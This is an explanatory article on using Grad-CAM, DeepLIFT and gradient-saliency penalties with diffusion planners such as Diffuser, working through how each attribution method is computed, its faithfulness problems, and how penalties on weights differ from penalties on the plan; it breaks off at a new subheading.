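# Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT penalties on neural planners, and whether they make decisions more interpretable

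## How a diffusion planner builds a plan, and what an attribution map of it shows

An attribution map scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to the network's output. If the network classifies photographs, the parts are pixels or patches. If it plans a robot's movements, they are the positions, speeds and motor commands that make up the plan. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT are two widely used methods for computing such maps. Most people compute a map to inspect it, but because it is an array of numbers, one can also calculate a penalty from it (for being jagged, say) and use the penalty to change the network or its output. The hope is that the model will then rely on sensible inputs and make decisions that people can follow.

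The best-known penalty of this kind on a planner comes from Lee, Kim and Choi's *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023). They applied it to Diffuser, which *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced. Diffuser generates a whole plan at once, up to hundreds of steps long, and an attribution map of the plan is hard to understand without some idea of how Diffuser builds it.

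### The plan as a table

Diffuser is an offline reinforcement learning method, which means it learns to act from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out. One of its test tasks is Maze2D, in which a ball has to travel through a maze to a goal. The ball earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing anywhere else, and the trip can take hundreds of steps. The recordings show a controller steering the ball between randomly selected places, so the movements in them aren't aimed at the goal in particular.

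At each time step four numbers describe the ball's state (its position and velocity, each with a horizontal and a vertical part) and two more describe the action, which is a push in each direction. A plan is then a table with one column per time step and one row per variable. With invented values it looks like this:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | … | Step 383 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | … | 7.00 |
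| Vertical position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | … | 9.00 |
| Horizontal velocity | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | … | 0.00 |
| Vertical velocity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | … | 0.00 |
| Horizontal push | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | … | 0.0 |
| Vertical push | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | … | 0.0 |

The number of columns is the planning horizon. Janner and colleagues set it to 384 for the largest of the three mazes, so the table has 6 × 384 = 2,304 numbers. The table is also called a "trajectory".

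### From noise to a plan

Many learned planners predict each step from the one they predicted before it, so small errors accumulate. Diffuser fills in all the columns together. Janner and colleagues argue that a sensible next step depends on where the ball is going as well as where it is, so there is no good reason to work from left to right.

For training, they took a recorded table, added random noise of random strength, and trained a network to predict the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖², where ε is the noise, τⁱ the noisy table and i the noise level. Once the network can do this, planning is the same process in reverse:

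1. Fill the whole table with random numbers.
2. Have the network estimate the noise, and compute from this a slightly cleaner table, μ.
3. Add a little fresh noise, whose size depends on the noise level.
4. Overwrite the entries that are already settled: the ball's actual state in the first column and, in the maze, the goal in the last.
5. Go back to 2, and stop when the noise level reaches zero.

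Denoising steps are separate from the time steps of the plan. For the large maze, Lee and colleagues used 256 denoising steps, each of which revises all 384 time steps.

The overwriting in step 4 works like inpainting, where an image model fills a blank patch to fit the surrounding pixels. The network consists of convolutions along the time axis, so each denoising step can only make a column consistent with nearby columns. Over many steps, this consistency extends along the whole path from start to goal. Because the convolutions don't fix the plan's length, starting with a wider table of noise produces a longer plan.

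So far the procedure produces plausible plans, in the sense of plans that resemble the recordings. To get plans that also earn a high reward, Janner and colleagues trained a second network, J, that takes a noisy plan and outputs a single number, an estimate of the total reward. Its gradient ∇J is a table of the same shape as the plan. Each entry is the rate at which the estimate would rise if the corresponding entry of the plan rose. At every denoising step the sampler shifts the plan in that direction:

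next plan = μ + αΣ∇J(μ) + noise

Here Σ is the variance of the fresh noise and α sets the strength of the push (0.1 in nearly all their tasks). This method, called guidance, aims to draw plans with probability proportional to p(τ)·exp(J(τ)), where p(τ) is how likely the plan τ is under the trained model, so that a plan has to be both plausible and rewarding. Guidance changes the plan without changing the weights of either network.

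The maze results did not depend on this gradient. Janner and colleagues fixed the start and goal of each maze plan by overwriting them, and the denoiser generated the rest. On the large maze, Diffuser scored 123.0, on a scale where anything above 100 beats a reference expert. The best competing learning method scored 58.6. The team used the reward gradient for simulated walking and running robots, with plans of 32 steps.

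### Plans that go through walls

No row of the table records where the maze's walls are. Plans avoid the walls only because the recorded trajectories never pass through one, and the network only approximates those recordings. A plan that runs straight through a wall can also change smoothly from one column to the next. Lee and colleagues show that Diffuser produces such plans in the large maze, where the ball cannot follow them. In a block-stacking task, they show plans in which a robot arm jumps away from its starting position or grasps a block that lies underneath others.

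Guidance itself is one source of the trouble. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that the reward network learns the wrong quantity. Training minimises squared error, so the network's output for a noisy plan tends towards the average reward of the clean plans that could lie behind it. Sampling from p(τ)·exp(J(τ)) instead requires the logarithm of the average of exp(reward). Suppose a noisy plan will turn into a plan with reward 4 with probability p, and otherwise into one with reward 0. The learned quantity is 4p and the correct one is log(1 − p + p·e⁴). Guidance steers the plan using the slope. At p = 0.5 the learned slope is 4 and the correct one is about 1.9, so guidance pushes about twice as hard as it should. At p = 0.01 the learned slope is still 4 but the correct one is about 35, so guidance pushes far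 too weakly.

Lee and Choi also prove that for some noisy plans this error is at least proportional to √d, where d is the number of entries in the plan. √d is 48 for the maze plan and about 27 for a 32-step plan of a simulated runner with 23 variables per step. The proof concerns specially chosen noisy plans and doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it shows that the error can grow with plan length, but not how large it usually is.

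The reward gradient also can't be the whole explanation, because Diffuser's maze plans go through walls even when the planner is given only a start and a goal, and Janner and colleagues use no reward gradient in that set-up. The fault there must lie with the denoiser, or with forcing its output to meet two fixed ends. Lee and Choi counted such failures by drawing several plans for each random pair of start and goal, and marking the pair as a failure if any plan crossed a wall. This measure is strict, and drawing more plans per pair can raise the number of failures but never lower it, but it seems the right one for safety.

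Newer planners have surpassed Diffuser. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 6,000 diffusion models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and found that drawing many unguided plans and picking the best can beat guidance. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 planner scores 197.4 on the large maze, against Diffuser's 123.0. Also checking whether the first steps of each plan are physically consistent raises the score to 200.6. Without this check, the planner can pick a path through a wall from a large pool of 500 plans, because the network that ranks the plans may score that path highly.

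Much of the current work uses mazes too large for any single recording to cross, so the planner has to stitch a long plan together from short overlapping pieces. These plans can still go through walls. If one piece goes left around an obstacle and the next goes right, averaging them where they overlap can send the path straight through the obstacle. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, found that in a giant maze, an earlier stitching method avoided the walls in only 15% to 60% of its plans, depending on the task.

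### What a map of the plan is a map of

An attribution map explains a single number. A classifier supplies one, such as its score for "dog", but Diffuser's denoiser outputs an entire table. To map why the plan goes left, someone first has to choose a number that depends on the plan. The map then shows how much each part of the table contributed to that number. Depending on the method, it may score every entry or only each column or stretch of columns.

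The simplest map, gradient saliency, is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Diffuser already computes one, because the table ∇J that steers the plan towards reward is a gradient saliency map of the reward estimate. People don't normally look at this table, but it would show which entries of the plan the estimate is most sensitive to.

Lee and colleagues (2023) instead computed attribution maps for a separate network, the gap predictor, which they trained to estimate how infeasible a plan is. In the maze examples they show, the high scores fall on the time steps where the path crosses a wall or turns abruptly. In block stacking, they fall on the movement that knocks over the tower. The map shows which part of the plan raised the estimate of infeasibility, but not why Diffuser generated a path through the wall, because the denoiser that generated the path is a different network.

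### Penalising a jagged map

A regulariser is an extra term added to an optimisation objective to favour simpler solutions. A common example is minimising prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets how strongly to favour simplicity. An attribution regulariser computes its term from an attribution map. Most work adds this term to the training loss, so it changes the network's weights. Lee and colleagues instead apply it alongside guidance while the plan is forming, which changes the plan but leaves the weights unchanged.

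Their term is the total variation of the map, which is the summed size of the differences between neighbouring values. For a map with one score per time step, M₁ to M_T, it is

TV(M) = |M₂ − M₁| + |M₃ − M₂| + … + |M_T − M_{T−1}|

Two attribution maps of a five-step plan can have the same total score, 9, but different total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring steps. The smooth map 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 has differences of 1, 1, 1 and 1, so its total variation is 4. The spiked map 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 has differences of 0, 9, 9 and 0, so its total variation is 18, and a penalty on total variation favours the smooth map.

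Total variation depends on the size of the scores as well as their pattern. The map 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 is as spiked as the earlier one, but its total variation is 4, the same as the smooth map's. So the penalty can fall because the whole map shrank. A smooth map is also not necessarily more accurate. If a plan is sound except for a single wall crossing at step 200, a map with a spike at step 200 may be exactly right.

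### Reliance and understanding

Claims that an attribution penalty makes a model "more interpretable" tend to run together two questions that need different evidence.

A model relies on an input to the degree that its output would change if that input changed. To measure this, one can reroute the path around the wall at step 200, change the other columns as little as possible, and see how far the estimate of infeasibility drops. A map is faithful if its scores match the results of such tests. Because the penalty acts on the map, a smoother map is expected and is by itself only weak evidence that the model's reliance has changed.

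Testing whether the map helps people understand the decision better requires human participants. One could show them plans with and without the map and ask which plans will fail, or at which step the ball will get stuck. If they answer no better with the map, it has not helped them with that task, however faithful it is.

A penalty might shift a network's reliance from a misleading input to a relevant one and still leave a map that nobody can read, or it might produce a tidy map that people find convincing while the network relies on the same inputs as before. The usual benchmark result, a higher score in the maze, measures neither reliance nor understanding, since the ball can reach the goal more often simply because the plans cross fewer walls.

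## Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT computed on a plan

The gap predictor outputs the single number that an attribution map needs. Lee and colleagues built it on the first half of Diffuser's denoiser and kept those trained weights fixed. Each filter in the first layer covers a few neighbouring columns of the plan across all six rows and produces a new row, called a channel or feature map, with one value per position. Deeper layers combine channels into new ones and shorten the time axis, so each position there represents several steps of the plan. The network then turns the last channels into y, its estimate of infeasibility.

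Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT all work backwards from y, but they measure different things, so they can give quite different maps of the same plan.

### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency scores the entry for variable v at time step t by its slope, ∂y/∂x_{v,t}. One backward pass gives the slopes for all 2,304 entries of a large-maze plan. The original version takes the absolute value of each slope, which hides whether an entry raises or lowers the output (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

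A slope measures sensitivity, which isn't the same as contribution. Ancona and colleagues use a formula for future capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The slopes are always 1.05 and 10. But if x₁ is 1,000 and x₂ is 10, the first investment contributes 1,050 and the second contributes 100. Multiplying each slope by its input gives these contributions, and many people use that product, gradient times input, as a map in its own right.

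Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, saw the same thing in a trained network. They simulated 2,000 cases in which the output was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and fitted a network to them. The slopes for X₁, X₂ and X₄ stayed close to 1 across test cases, although the values of those inputs, and so their contributions, varied. On a plan, units are a further problem. A velocity of 0.02 can have a steep slope simply because velocities are small numbers. Lee and colleagues put the state variables on a common scale first, which should reduce this effect.

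### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed *Grad-CAM* for images, but it can be applied to a plan by replacing the image's two dimensions with time. It starts from a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Let A^k_u be the value of channel k at position u in that layer, and let U be the number of positions.

1. Average the slopes of each channel over time: α_k = (1/U) Σ_u ∂y/∂A^k_u.
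2. Use these averages as weights and add up the channels at each position: Σ_k α_k A^k_u.
3. Replace negative sums with zero. This operation is the ReLU: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).
4. Stretch the result to the length of the plan by interpolation.

In an invented case with two channels and four positions, the slopes average 2/4 = 0.5 for channel 1 and −1/4 = −0.25 for channel 2.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
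|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 1, slope | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2, value | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Channel 2, slope | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

At position 3, for example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If the plan has eight steps, linear interpolation stretches the four scores to 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1.125, 1.375, 1.125, 0.375, 0.

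The map peaks at position 3, yet both slopes there are zero, so a small change to either channel at that position would not change y. The averaging in step 1 causes this mismatch. Channel 1 matters only at position 2, but its weight of 0.5 applies everywhere, so the map is highest where the channel is highest. The method's basic flaw, according to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), is that a channel's contribution to the map can only copy or invert the channel's own pattern of highs and lows. The paper proposes HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its own slope before adding up the channels. In the example this gives −4, 4, 0, 0, which peaks at position 2.

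Averaging loses nothing if the network takes the mean of each channel over all positions and then computes y as a weighted sum of those means, because each channel's slope is then the same at every position. A planner's network may not end this way. The reward network that Janner and colleagues trained for Diffuser uses the first half of the denoiser's architecture and ends in a linear layer. If such a layer has a separate weight for each position, the slopes differ along the plan and Grad-CAM discards the differences.

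The ReLU also means something different on a planner. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because, in a photograph, the negative regions probably belong to some other class. The gap predictor has no other classes, so a negative score marks a stretch of the plan that makes the plan look more feasible, and the ReLU deletes that score. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies Grad-CAM to networks that give images a numerical authenticity rating, describes the map simply as the weighted sum, with positive values for regions that raise the rating. Either version makes sense for a plan, but readers of the map should know which one was used.

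Grad-CAM gives a single score for each stretch of time, because the first convolution already mixes the rows of the plan. It may show that something is wrong around step 200, but not whether the problem is in the position, the velocity or the push. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) used simulated heart recordings of a similar shape, with 12 leads and 200 time steps. They trained three networks to locate an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart, but made maps only for the one that treats a recording as a two-dimensional image, because it let them score each lead separately with a variant of Grad-CAM. Diffuser's convolutions run along time only, so scoring each row of a plan this way would require a different network.

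### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, start from a comparison. The user picks a baseline, x⁰, and runs both the baseline and the actual input through the network, recording the value of every unit each time. Write Δ for the actual value minus the baseline value. DeepLIFT divides Δy among the inputs so that the contributions C_i add up exactly:

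Σ_i C_i = Δy = y − y⁰

To find the contributions, it passes multipliers back through the network. A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference, m = C/Δx. Where a layer just computes a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, the rescale rule sets the multiplier to

m = Δoutput / Δinput

This is the average slope of the function between its baseline value and its actual value, whereas gradient saliency uses the slope at the actual value alone. If the two values are nearly equal, the ratio becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope instead. It then applies the chain rule, multiplying the slopes along each path from an input to the output and adding the products to get the input's total multiplier. The input's contribution is this multiplier times its difference from the baseline.

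Shrikumar and colleagues show the benefit with a tiny network that has one ReLU unit, h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), and output y = 1 − h. Suppose i₁ and i₂ are the sizes of two abrupt jumps in a plan and y is the estimated infeasibility. The estimate rises with i₁ + i₂ until it reaches 1, then stays there. When both inputs are 1, h = 0 and y = 1. Both gradients are zero, so gradient saliency gives a blank map for a plan with the highest possible score. Removing either jump alone doesn't change the score, because the other is enough to keep y at 1.

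With a baseline of i₁ = i₂ = 0, the unit receives 1 and outputs 1, so y⁰ = 0. The multiplier across the ReLU is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying this by the weights of −1 before and after the ReLU gives a multiplier of 0.5 from i₁ to y, and the same from i₂. Each input therefore contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the whole rise of 1 in y.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. For a unit ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, gradient times input attributes 10.01 to x and −10 to the constant, but just below x = 10 both scores are zero. DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero attributes 0.01 to x, which is how much the output has risen.

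The rescale rule can miss an input's contribution when the output depends on two inputs together. Take y = min(i₁, i₂) with i₁ = 3, i₂ = 2 and a zero baseline. The rule gives i₂ the full contribution of 2 and i₁ nothing, although y would be zero without i₁. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input 1. Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same problem in an experiment with simulated DNA, which, like a plan, is a sequence (200 positions, four possible letters). When the task was to detect whether a sequence contained both of two short patterns, the rescale rule sometimes gave one of them no positive score. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this.

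#### When DeepLIFT is just gradient times input

Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the rescale rule equals (x − x⁰) times a modified gradient, in which the average slope of each nonlinearity replaces its local slope. The modification makes no difference when the baseline is zero, the layers have no additive constants, and every nonlinearity is a ReLU. Every unit is then zero on the baseline, so the average slope is ReLU(z)/z, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. That is also the local slope of the ReLU, so DeepLIFT gives the same map as gradient times input. In the example with two jumps, the maps differ only because of the constant 1 inside the unit.

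*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) relates DeepLIFT to Integrated Gradients, which takes more computation because it averages the gradient over many points between the baseline and the input. For small differences from the baseline, the two methods agree if the network has only linear layers and non-decreasing nonlinearities, with no skip connections.

Diffuser's network satisfies neither set of conditions. Its blocks have skip connections, and its nonlinearity is Mish, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips below zero and comes back up. Mish outputs about −0.22 at both −0.5 and −2.3, so if a unit receives one value on the baseline and the other on the plan, the rescale rule passes back almost nothing. The blocks also contain group normalisation, which divides a group of values by their spread. The result therefore depends on products of quantities that all vary with the input,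 and products can break the rule that contributions add up to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues demonstrate this with ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 with a zero baseline, the output rises by 3, but their version of DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution of 3, for a total of 6. Lee and colleagues used DeepLIFT on plans for simulated walking and running robots but don't describe how they handled these layers, so it is unclear whether the contributions in their maps add up.

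### What each map contains and costs

| | Gradient saliency | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Slope of y at the actual plan | Channel values weighted by average slopes | Share of the difference between y and its baseline value |
| Scores for a 6 × 384 plan | One per variable per step (2,304) | One per stretch of time, stretched to 384 | One per variable per step (2,304) |
| Negative scores | Kept, unless one takes absolute values | Usually set to zero | Kept |
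| Sum of the scores | No general meaning | No general meaning | y − y⁰, if the network permits |
| What the user must choose | Nothing further | A layer | A baseline and a rule |
| Backward pass | Through the whole network | From y to the chosen layer | Through the whole network, with multipliers |

Adding up the six DeepLIFT scores in each column gives one score per time step. This preserves the total, but contributions of +3 from the position and −3 from the velocity cancel to zero. Adding absolute values avoids the cancellation but does not preserve the total.

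Grad-CAM's results depend a good deal on the choice of layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps were much worse at distinguishing classes when computed from shallow layers than from deep ones. But each position in a deep layer draws on a wide window of the plan, and stretching the map to the size of the plan assumes that whatever the channel responded to lies near the middle of that window.

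DeepLIFT's baseline is harder to choose, because each baseline changes what the contributions measure. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used a blank image. For DNA they used the typical frequencies of the letters, or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence. A plan has no obvious blank version. A table of zeros describes a ball that never moves, and depending on how the coordinates are scaled, the ball might be inside a wall. A feasible plan between the same start and goal seems more informative, since the contributions would then explain why this plan looks worse than a sound one. But the start and goal positions would score exactly zero, because they don't differ from the baseline. The choice of baseline had a strong effect in Koenen and Wright's simulation, where X₂ averaged 2. X₂ typically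 contributed about 2 when the baseline was zero, and about nothing when the baseline was its own average. Lee and colleagues don't report their baseline.

All three methods take little compute. Gradient saliency takes one forward and one backward pass, and Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. DeepLIFT needs an additional forward pass for the baseline. The baseline's values change at each denoising step because the gap predictor also takes the noise level as an input, but one can store them for each level and reuse them. Integrated Gradients needs a backward pass for every point it averages over. With 50 points and the 256 denoising steps of a large-maze plan, it would need 12,800 backward passes per plan, while DeepLIFT would need 256.

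Someone mapping a different output would have to choose carefully which number to explain. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, studied networks that predict a direction by outputting a vector and discarding its length. One half of their synthetic images affected only the length, yet standard attribution placed up to 72% of the total score on that half. A map of the ball's direction could likewise highlight entries that affect only its speed. The gap predictor avoids this problem because its output is a single number, no part of which is discarded.

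### Known faithfulness problems

Most tests of these methods use image classifiers, so they are indirect evidence about plans. A basic test is to scramble a network's trained weights and see whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Grad-CAM generally passes. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a leaf disease classifier, scrambling the last layers turned sharply localised Grad-CAM maps into nearly uniform ones.

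Passing this test is a minimal requirement, and Grad-CAM has a more serious defect. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an image classifier built so that it could not use the lower part of the picture. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives still gave positive scores to that part. The paper also derives the effect mathematically for Grad-CAM on a simple untrained network. The worked example above shows how this can happen, since a channel that matters in one place keeps its weight everywhere else it is active. On a plan, Grad-CAM could therefore highlight time steps that have no effect on y. HiResCAM and similar variants address the averaging, but *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the whole family as relying on heuristics without a solid theory.

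Sharper maps aren't always better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fit tightly around the fingers in this study. When only the highlighted region remained visible, the classifier's confidence fell by 97% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 54% with Grad-CAM. Part of this gap arises because a tighter map leaves less of the picture visible. But Grad-CAM also did better when the researchers deleted pixels in order of their scores, a test that doesn't depend on the size of the highlighted region.

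A more accurate network doesn't reliably have more faithful maps, either. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) covers 90 versions of three image classifiers. One measure of how faithful the Grad-CAM maps were, the correlation between the scores and the effect of changing the input, showed no consistent trend with accuracy. The two more complex architectures did have more faithful maps than the simpler one. So training a more accurate gap predictor might not make its Grad-CAM maps more faithful.

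DeepLIFT is attractive because its contributions add up to the total, but so would many other divisions of it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* about Integrated Gradients, which has the same property. They say that whether a map is faithful remains an empirical question. (Two of them, Kyowoon Lee and Jaesik Choi, also developed the penalty on Diffuser's plans.) In *H-Sets* (2026), DeepLIFT's maps sometimes concentrated on few pixels about as well as those of competing methods, but their faithfulness was not consistently high. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) proves that DeepLIFT can violate a symmetry requirement, because its scores depend on the weights and paths from each input to the output.

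A baseline can cause trouble even when it is a sensible point of comparison. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network's gradients are unreliable for inputs unlike its training data, and that methods which pass through such inputs pick up noise. DeepLIFT evaluates the network only at the actual input and the baseline, but the baseline may itself be unlike the training data. Lee and colleagues trained the gap predictor on plans at every level of noise, so a half-finished plan should resemble its training data, but a table of zeros may not.

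A more general objection is that scoring the entries of a sequence one by one leaves out the relations between them. In a wall crossing, for example, each position may be fine even though the move from one to the next is impossible. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that flat lists of scores can't faithfully explain how a time-series model works, because they omit how the inputs depend on one another. That argument is about explaining a model's behaviour as a whole. A map of a single plan has a narrower purpose, and pointing to the steps around a crossing may be enough for it.

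Checking whether an explanation is faithful is harder for a plan than for a photograph, partly because the answer depends on the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing tests differ in which model response they count as favourable and in how they combine many comparisons into one number. With plans, the usual deletion test is also likely to mislead. Setting the ball's position at step 200 to zero creates large jumps into and out of that step, so a good gap predictor should rate the plan as less feasible, even if step 200 was the original problem. Rerouting the path around the wall avoids this, but someone has to construct the detour for each plan.

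## Penalties that change the weights and penalties that change the plan

An attribution map depends on the network's weights and on the input, so there are two ways to lower a penalty on the map. Let Φ(θ, x) be the map of input x for a network with weights θ, and let Ω be the function that scores the map, such as its total variation. A training penalty changes the weights. It looks for the θ that minimises

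task loss + λ · Ω(Φ(θ, x)),

averaged over the training inputs, where λ sets how much the map counts. A sampling-time penalty keeps θ fixed and moves the input a short way downhill:

new x = x − s · ∇ₓΩ(Φ(θ, x)),

where s is the step size. On a planner, x is the half-finished plan.

Training and sampling-time penalties can use the same Ω and Φ, and people call both regularisers, but only a training penalty changes the network. The changed network then processes every later input differently with no extra computation. A sampling-time penalty changes a single plan, so the whole procedure must be repeated for the next one.

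### One step of each kind

Suppose a network computes y = w₁a + w₂b, with weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 and inputs a = b = 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT assigns contributions of w₁a = 3 to input a and w₂b = 1 to input b. The total variation of this two-entry map is |w₁a − w₂b| = 2.

Lowering it by changing the input requires its slopes with respect to a and b, which are 3 and −1. A step of 0.1 against these slopes lowers a by 0.3 and raises b by 0.1. Lowering it by changing the weights requires its slopes with respect to w₁ and w₂, which are 1 and −1. A step of 0.1 against these slopes lowers w₁ by 0.1 and raises w₂ by 0.1.

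| | Start | After a step on the input | After a step on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs a, b | 1, 1 | 0.7, 1.1 | 1, 1 |
| Weights w₁, w₂ | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2.9, 1.1 |
| Contributions | 3, 1 | 2.1, 1.1 | 2.9, 1.1 |
| Difference (the penalty) | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Output y | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |

The input step lowers the penalty more, but only because the weights are larger than the inputs here. More importantly, only the weight step changes how strongly y depends on a. Raising a by 1 raises y by 2.9 after the weight step, but still by 3 after the input step. In a nonlinear network the slopes vary from plan to plan, so a sampling-time penalty can move a plan to a point where the network's output depends on different entries, although it would have depended on those entries at that point even without the penalty.

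The input step also lowers y, from 4 to 3.2. If y is an estimate of infeasibility, the new plan looks more feasible, but this shouldn't be credited to the smoother map, because lowering a alone would also have reduced y. The weight step leaves y at 4 for this input but changes it for others. At a = 2 and b = 0, for example, y falls from 6 to 5.8.

During training, the task loss limits such changes to a degree that depends on the data. If the only training example were a = b = 1 with a target of 4, weights of 2 and 2 would fit it as well as 3 and 1, and would bring the penalty to zero without raising the task loss. If a and b vary independently and the targets follow 3a + b, evening out the weights reduces accuracy. Suppose a and b are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the penalty is λ|w₁ − w₂|. At λ = 1, the best weights are 2.5 and 1.5, with a mean squared error of 0.5. A training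 penalty therefore reduces accuracy least when several rules fit the data equally well, and many of the experiments below use data deliberately built to be ambiguous in this way.

### Why a saliency penalty may not move the plan at all

If the map in the example is gradient saliency instead of DeepLIFT, its entries are the slopes 3 and 1, and its total variation is again 2. A step on the weights works as before, but a step on the input does nothing. The slopes don't depend on a or b, so the gradient of the penalty with respect to the input is zero.

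The same happens in any piecewise-linear network, such as one with only linear layers and ReLUs. As long as the same units stay active, the whole network is a linear formula with constant slopes. The slopes jump when a unit switches on or off, but a jump gives no gradient to follow. A single unit is enough to show why training escapes the problem. Let y = v·h(wx), where h is the nonlinearity. The saliency of x is v·w·h′(wx), and its derivatives are

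- with respect to the input x: v·w²·h″(wx)
- with respect to the weight w: v·h′(wx) + v·w·x·h″(wx).

For a ReLU, h″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the saliency's derivative with respect to the plan vanishes. Its derivative with respect to the weight still equals v whenever the unit is active. We can therefore use a saliency penalty to train a ReLU network, but not to steer a plan.

Penalties on Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do give a gradient in such a network. Grad-CAM multiplies the averaged slopes by channel values, which vary with the plan even where the slopes are constant, and DeepLIFT multiplies by the difference from the baseline. Diffuser's nonlinearity, Mish, is curved, so a saliency penalty on a network built from it would change the plan somewhat. But the change would depend on how sharply the network curves at that plan, which has little to do with how much each entry contributes.

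Classifiers can also avoid zero second derivatives by computing attribution maps from log-probabilities instead of raw class scores, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) do in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of its score minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all class scores. Those probabilities change with the input even when every score is locally linear, so the second derivatives are no longer zero. The gap predictor has no class probabilities, so it can't use this method.

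### Suppressing inputs that should not matter

Training penalties came first. According to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, Drucker and Le Cun had already shown in 1992 that penalising the size of the whole input gradient can help a network generalise. Ross and colleagues made the penalty selective. Someone marks the inputs that should be irrelevant with a table A, where A_nd = 1 if input d should not matter for example n, and the training loss gains the term

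λ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²,

where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. They chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs and not to enlarge those of relevant ones, because even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it ought to be.

Their main test, Decoy MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on the original digits.

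A sampling-time penalty could not have done this. Applied to an image, it would have altered the square (and probably the digit), but the network would still have relied on the square's shade in the next image.

Choosing λ is awkward because the usual method picks the value that does best on held-out data, which often contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the task loss are about equal. In their tests, setting λ too high or too low by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

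Marking examples also takes a lot of work. In a toy task that two rules could solve, switching the network from one rule to the other took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data. Including marked examples in every training batch cut this to 50. Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no marks. They trained one network, then trained a second with a penalty on its gradients wherever the first network's were large, and so on. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the normal accuracy, but the method produces a set of networks that work for different reasons, and a person still has to choose among them.

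#### Penalising groups of inputs

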